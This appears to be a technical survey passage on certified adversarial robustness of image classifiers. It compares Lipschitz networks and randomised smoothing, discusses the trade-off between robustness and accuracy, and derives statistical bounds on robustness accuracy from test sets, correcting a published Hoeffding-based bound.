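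LipNeXt's claimed improvement of about three points over earlier Lipschitz networks on ImageNet at 36/255 holds against networks such as BRONet when they are trained only on real images. When BRONet is trained with generated images, it certifies 40.7%, with a clean accuracy of 52.3%. LipNeXt certifies half a point more than that without using generated images. Brau and colleagues also warn that LipNeXt's low-precision training makes its Lipschitz constant depend on the arithmetic of the whole training process. If rounding leaves the final matrices slightly too large, the certified radii will also be slightly too large.

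These are records for certificates without a failure probability. Randomised smoothing certifies more ImageNet images, both at the budget of about 36/255 compared earlier and at an ℓ2 radius of 1. At the larger radius, Cohen and colleagues had already certified 37% of 500 images in 2019, compared with LipNeXt's 22.4%.

Brau and colleagues give 74% as the state-of-the-art accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a figure for the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the network that reached it on 300 million generated images. The 74% is an upper bound on that network's robustness accuracy, while the certified accuracies at the same budget are lower bounds for other networks. The difference between them therefore combines a real difference in robustness with robustness that current verifiers cannot prove.

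### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

Every method in the table has lower clean accuracy than an ordinary network can reach on the same dataset. Whether this loss is unavoidable depends partly on the data.

A classifier with higher accuracy can have lower robustness accuracy. Suppose each input has two features. The first is 1 or −1, and its sign matches the class (positive for A, negative for B) for 90% of the inputs. The second is 0.05 for every input of class A and −0.05 for every input of class B. A classifier that uses only the second feature is right on every unperturbed input, but an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can flip the sign of that feature on any input, so robustness accuracy is 0%. A classifier that uses only the sign of the first feature is right on 90% of the inputs, and no change within the budget affects its output, so robustness accuracy is also 90%.

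No classifier can have both perfect accuracy and a robustness accuracy of 90%. The inputs (1, 0.05) and (1, −0.05) are 0.1 apart but belong to different classes. A classifier that is robust at either input gives both the same label, so it is wrong on one of them. The same applies when the first feature is −1. Any perfectly accurate classifier therefore has a robustness accuracy of 0%, and any classifier with a robustness accuracy of 90% is wrong on the remaining 10%.

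Robustness and accuracy conflict when an attacker can turn a real input of one class into a real input of another. On standard image datasets, inputs of different classes seem to lie too far apart for an attacker to do this within the usual perturbation budgets. Robustness therefore need not reduce accuracy on those images, according to the existence proof that Mangal and colleagues cite.

Experiments suggest that much of the present loss in accuracy comes from the methods. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt networks on 400 ImageNet classes and certified them at an ℓ2 budget of 1. Making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. When they added generated images to the CIFAR-10 training set of the 256-million-parameter network, clean accuracy rose from 85.0% to 88.2%, and certified accuracy at a budget of 108/255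 rose from 43.3% to 54.9%. If the earlier clean accuracy had been the highest compatible with that level of robustness, both figures could not have risen together.

For a fixed design and dataset, however, robustness clearly trades off against clean accuracy. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reached 57.0% clean accuracy on ImageNet when trained for a budget of 36/255, but only 41.0% when trained for a budget of 1. According to Brau and colleagues, raising the temperature, a setting in one common loss function, similarly increases certified accuracy at large radii and lowers clean accuracy.

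*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) suggests one reason for the trade-off. It argues that generated images help because they are easier to classify on average. Hard training images improve ordinary accuracy but not robustness, because they are not naturally robust. The evidence is indirect. Networks learned the generated images faster, and training on them alone made the results worse.

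The cost of being robust also differs from the cost of being provably robust. Melis and colleagues trained several networks of the same seven-layer design on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a robust teacher on unaltered images only | 81.32% | 0.52% |
| Adversarial training (the teacher) | 78.95% | 42.48% |
| AD-CERT, with 35.84% certified | 53.69% | 36.69% |

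The teacher's clean accuracy is 2.4 points lower than that of the network in the top row, but its accuracy under attack is about 42 points higher. The AD-CERT network's clean accuracy is another 25 points lower, and it is also less accurate under attack than the teacher. Most of the loss in clean accuracy therefore seems to come from making the network easy to verify. The comparison is imperfect, because ordinary training might have produced a more accurate network than the one in the top row, and the teacher's robustness is unproven. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, however, the AD-CERT network was more accurate under attack than its teacher (94.64% compared with 93.83%).

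Even a loss that is avoidable in principle may take too much data or computation to remove. Brau and colleagues cite a finding by Prach and Lampert that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so each further gain needs twice as much data as the one before. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach 74% accuracy under attack. By extrapolation, they predict a plateau near 90%, which would take about 10³⁰ operations to reach, roughly a billion times as many.

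## Estimating robustness accuracy from a test set

The bounds on robustness accuracy in the previous section apply only to the inputs in a test set. A claim about the data distribution D, which also covers inputs that nobody has collected yet, requires another step. Chen and colleagues call the result a global certificate.

Let s be the probability that a local certificate P succeeds on a labelled input drawn from D. Since P implies R, s cannot exceed robustness accuracy:

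s = Pr[P(x, y)] ≤ Pr[R(x, y)]

Computing s exactly would require knowing D, but we can estimate s by running P on m test inputs. The share on which P succeeds, written ŝ, is probably close to s, and a statistical bound based on ŝ gives a lower limit on s that holds with a stated confidence. The inequality above is certain if P is sound, but this lower limit could still be too high if the test set happens to contain unusually easy inputs.

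### What the estimate assumes

The test inputs must be independent draws from the distribution the classifier will face in use. If 10,000 test images come from 100 videos, each made up of nearly identical frames, they provide little more information than 100 images would. This requirement applies only to the original inputs. An attacker may alter each one within the budget, because R already covers every such change.

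Researchers must also fix the classifier, the certificate and the budget before looking at the results. Suppose a researcher trains 20 networks, each with s = 60%, and tests them all on independent sets of 500 images. The best of the 20 will typically show a certified share of about 64% by luck. To correct for this, the researcher can test the chosen network again on new images, or divide the permitted failure probability by 20, which makes the bound hold for all 20 networks at once. In the MNIST experiment on rounded digits, the limit on the size of S(x) is part of the certificate, so it must also be set without regard to the results.

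### A mistake in the published bound

In their Proposition 2, Chen and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of test set,

robustness accuracy ≥ (1 − √(ln(1/δ)/(2m))) × ŝ

They derive this from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results can stray from its expected value. For m yes/no results, the probability that ŝ exceeds s by t or more is at most e^(−2mt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives t = √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), so the correct conclusion is a subtraction:

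s ≥ ŝ − √(ln(1/δ)/(2m))

The printed formula subtracts tŝ from ŝ, and tŝ is less than t whenever ŝ is below 100%. With 10,000 digits and δ = 0.01, t is 0.0152, or 1.52 percentage points.

An exact binomial bound is better than either formula. It is the value of s at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have probability δ. The table compares the three at 99% confidence.

| Budget ε | Certified digits | Printed bound | Hoeffding, subtracted | Exact binomial |
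|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 96.43% | 94.97% | 94.91% | 95.97% |
| 0.15 | 69.01% | 67.96% | 67.49% | 67.92% |
| 0.20 | 24.96% | 24.58% | 23.44% | 23.96% |
| 0.25 | 10.37% | 10.21% | 8.85% | 9.67% |
| 0.30 | 4.31% | 4.24% | 2.79% | 3.85% |

At a budget of 0.10, the printed bound is still valid despite the mistake. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible spread, which occurs when s is 50%, but results near 96% vary much less, so the printed bound is still a percentage point below the exact one. This slack disappears when the certified share falls to about 70%, and below that the printed bound is too high. If s were 4.24%, more than a third of test sets of this size would contain at least 431 certified digits, the number found at ε = 0.30. The bound of 4.24% therefore has a confidence of less than two thirds, not 99%.

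Correcting the proposition strengthens the main MNIST result, because the exact bound raises the guaranteed robustness accuracy at a budget of 0.10 from 94.97% to 95.97%. At the same budget, the system is provably not robust on 227 of the 10,000 test digits, so the same method shows with 99% confidence that its robustness accuracy is below 98.06%. Both limits hold together with at least 98% confidence, apart from the flaw at ties and provided that the MNIST test digits are a fair sample of the digits the system will read.

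### Small test sets

Many certificates take too long to run on 10,000 images. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025), for example, uses 500 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from CIFAR-10. The next table shows how precise the estimate is when a certificate succeeds on 60% of the test images.

| Test images | 95% interval for s | 99% lower bound, exact | 99% lower bound, Hoeffding |
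|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 53% to 67% | 51.5% | 49.3% |
| 500 | 55.6% to 64.3% | 54.7% | 53.2% |
| 1,000 | 56.9% to 63.1% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| 10,000 | 59.0% to 61.0% | 58.9% | 58.5% |

With 500 images the interval is almost nine points wide, which is more than most of the improvements that papers on certified robustness report.

How researchers pick the subset also matters. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) follows an earlier protocol and takes every 20th image of CIFAR-10 and every 100th of ImageNet. A fixed pattern is as good as a random draw only if the order of the images is unrelated to how hard they are. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes. If they are sorted by class, taking every 100th image covers only half of the classes.

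Comparisons between methods are more precise than these intervals suggest when every method runs on the same images. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) evaluated three groups of smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers on test sets of different sizes. Two groups used standard smoothing, one with published training settings and the other with retuned settings. The third used the paper's own method, which reduces the noise in the most important parts of an image. The table gives their accuracy at radius 0 with σ = 1, averaged over three training runs.

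| Test images | Published settings | Retuned settings | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 45.0% | 48.0% | 49.3% |
| 500 | 45.9% | 49.1% | 50.5% |
| 10,000 | 46.8% | 50.0% | 51.5% |

The 200 images were harder than average, so every method scored about two points lower on them than on the full test set. But the differences between methods changed by at most 0.4 points.

Such a comparison depends on the images on which the two methods disagree. Suppose that, out of 500 images, method A alone certifies 30 and method B alone certifies 20. Method A then leads by two percentage points, but two equally good methods would split 50 disagreements at least this unevenly about one time in five, so the lead is weak evidence that A is better.

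### When each certificate can also be wrong

Randomised smoothing adds a second source of error, since each certificate has its own failure probability α. On an input that is not robust, the algorithm wrongly certifies the correct label with probability at most α. Let q be the probability that it certifies the correct label of a random input. Then

q ≤ robustness accuracy + α × (1 − robustness accuracy)

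and rearranging gives

robustness accuracy ≥ (q − α)/(1 − α)

Suppose the algorithm certifies 185 of 500 images, or 37%, with α = 0.001. The exact 99% lower bound on q is 32.0%, and the correction for false certificates reduces this to 31.9%. The small number of images therefore costs five points and the noise only a tenth of a point. (The algorithm must draw fresh noise for each image, since otherwise the 500 results are not independent.)

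A claim that every certificate in the set is true needs a much smaller α, about 0.00002 for 99% confidence with 500 images.

### Variation between training runs

All of these bounds describe one trained network, not the training method. The same method could have produced a different network from the same data, because training involves random choices, such as the initial weights. A number called the seed determines these choices.

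Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much the seed affects certified robustness. They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST and ten to detect frost in a NASA dataset of Mars images, changing only the seed within each group. They stopped training when a network reached 99.4% test accuracy on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images. They then gave the verifier α,β-CROWN five minutes per image to prove stability on the first 100 test images, at several ℓ∞ budgets. The table gives all three MNIST budgets and three of the six Mars budgets. The last column shows how closely a network's result on the first 50 images matched its result on the other 50.

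| Dataset | Budget | Mean certified | Standard deviation between seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

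The ordinary accuracy of the MNIST networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, but their certified shares differed by up to 83 points between the best and worst seeds. Le and Cao compare this spread with the gains in certified robustness reported in 11 papers. Each paper's largest gain is between 2.04 and 9.85 points, and none of the papers gives a confidence interval. Le and Cao conclude that such gains are probably unconvincing.

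The experiment shows that the seed can matter a great deal, but it is weaker evidence about those 11 papers. Le and Cao did nothing in training to make their networks robust or easy to certify, while most of the papers propose methods for doing so. The MNIST budgets are also far below the usual 0.1 and 0.3, in a range where the certified share falls steeply. Between 0.006 and 0.008, the mean falls by about 30 points for each 0.001 of budget, so a standard deviation of 28.9 points could come from networks whose certifiable radii differ by only about 0.001, or 14%. On the Mars images, the standard deviation exceeded 8.5 points, the second-largest gain in the survey, only at the largest budget. At the other five budgets, it was between 4.9 and 6.3 points.

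Networks trained for smoothing seem to vary much less. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* reports accuracy at radius 0 on the full test set, with a standard deviation over three seeds of 1.7 points for the published settings, 0.5 for the retuned settings and 0.4 for the adaptive method. The spread may be larger at larger radii.

Ranking methods by a single run of each can mislead even when the spread between seeds is small. If the standard deviation between seeds is one point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Two equally good methods would then differ by two points or more about one time in six. With five runs of each method, the averages would differ by that much less than once in 500 comparisons. More test images would not help, because the variation comes from the networks. The near-perfect correlation between the networks' results on the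 two halves of the MNIST images supports this.

The correlation was as low as 0.31 on the Mars images. Le and Cao take this as a sign that a lucky seed may lose its advantage on new data. But those networks also differed less from one another, and 50 images may be too few to rank them.

Le and Cao also object to training several networks and keeping the one with the highest certified share, which they regard as tuning on the test set. The objection is right if the researcher then reports that share as the method's result. However, a company that deploys only one network has good reason to train several and choose the best. It then needs to run the certificate again on images that were not used to make the choice, and the bounds above apply to the new result.

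### The gap between training and test robustness

Training images cannot replace a test set, because the network's weights depend on them. The gap between training and test results can be much larger for robustness than for ordinary accuracy, as it was for the CIFAR-10 network that Chen and colleagues retrained on rounded photographs. They offer an explanation based on the sets of reachable images, and they also see the gap as a sign that there is too little training data for robustness.

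Learning theory gives some support to the idea that robustness can take far more data. Gourdeau proves that, for monotone conjunctions on uniformly random bits, the number of training examples needed for robust learning grows at least exponentially with the number of bits the attacker may flip. The earlier rule with 20 positions suggests why. A learner needs roughly a million random strings to see one labelled 1, but an attacker can create one with about ten flips. If the rule had two more positions, the attacker would need one more flip on average and the learner would need four times as many examples.

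Gourdeau shows that a manageable number of examples suffices if nearby strings have similar probabilities and the attacker is weak enough that the number of flips grows no faster than the logarithm of the string's length. These theorems use the error-region definition and do not carry over to R, since a classifier that always outputs 0 satisfies R on nearly all of these strings.

Hoeffding's term √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) depends only on the number of test inputs m and the confidence level 1 − δ, so it stays the same for larger images, larger budgets and more complicated networks. Estimating robustness accuracy to a given precision therefore takes the same number of test inputs as estimating ordinary accuracy, although a larger budget makes each certificate harder to compute.

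### When the inputs change

The global certificate applies to inputs drawn from D, so it can fail when the classifier receives inputs from a different distribution. If the change is limited, a weaker guarantee may still hold. Suppose 90% of the inputs still come from D and 10% come from a new, unknown source. In the worst case, the classifier is robust on none of the new inputs, and a guarantee of 95.97% falls to 0.9 × 95.97%, or 86.4%.

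If only the proportions of the classes change, robustness accuracy is at least the lowest of the lower bounds estimated separately for each class, whatever the new proportions are. But each of these bounds is estimated from fewer images. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, and for all ten bounds to hold together with 99% confidence, Hoeffding's term rises from 1.5 percentage points to 5.9.

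Zargarbashi and colleagues face the same problem with their proxy certificate, whose threshold depends on a sample of unaltered inputs. They suggest retuning the threshold on a few recent inputs when the distribution shifts, which requires running the full certificate only on those inputs. Retuning needs no labels because it concerns stability, but a new estimate of robustness accuracy does, since a classifier can be stable and wrong. The operator also has to know that the recent inputs are unaltered, which is hard to check when an attacker may have supplied some of them.

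Robustness accuracy is an average over inputs x drawn from D, where the attacker chooses only the change to x. An attacker who also chooses the starting input can make this average irrelevant. For example, someone who wants a system to misread a digit, no matter which one, can look for a digit on which R is false and start there.

With a robustness accuracy of 95.97%, about one random digit in 25 is either already misclassified or vulnerable to an attack within the budget, so an attacker may not need long to find one. An attacker with full knowledge of the network can search on a private copy and submit only the digit they find, so limiting the number of submissions does not prevent this.

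None of this affects the local certificates. A proof for a particular digit holds however rare that digit is and whoever chose it.
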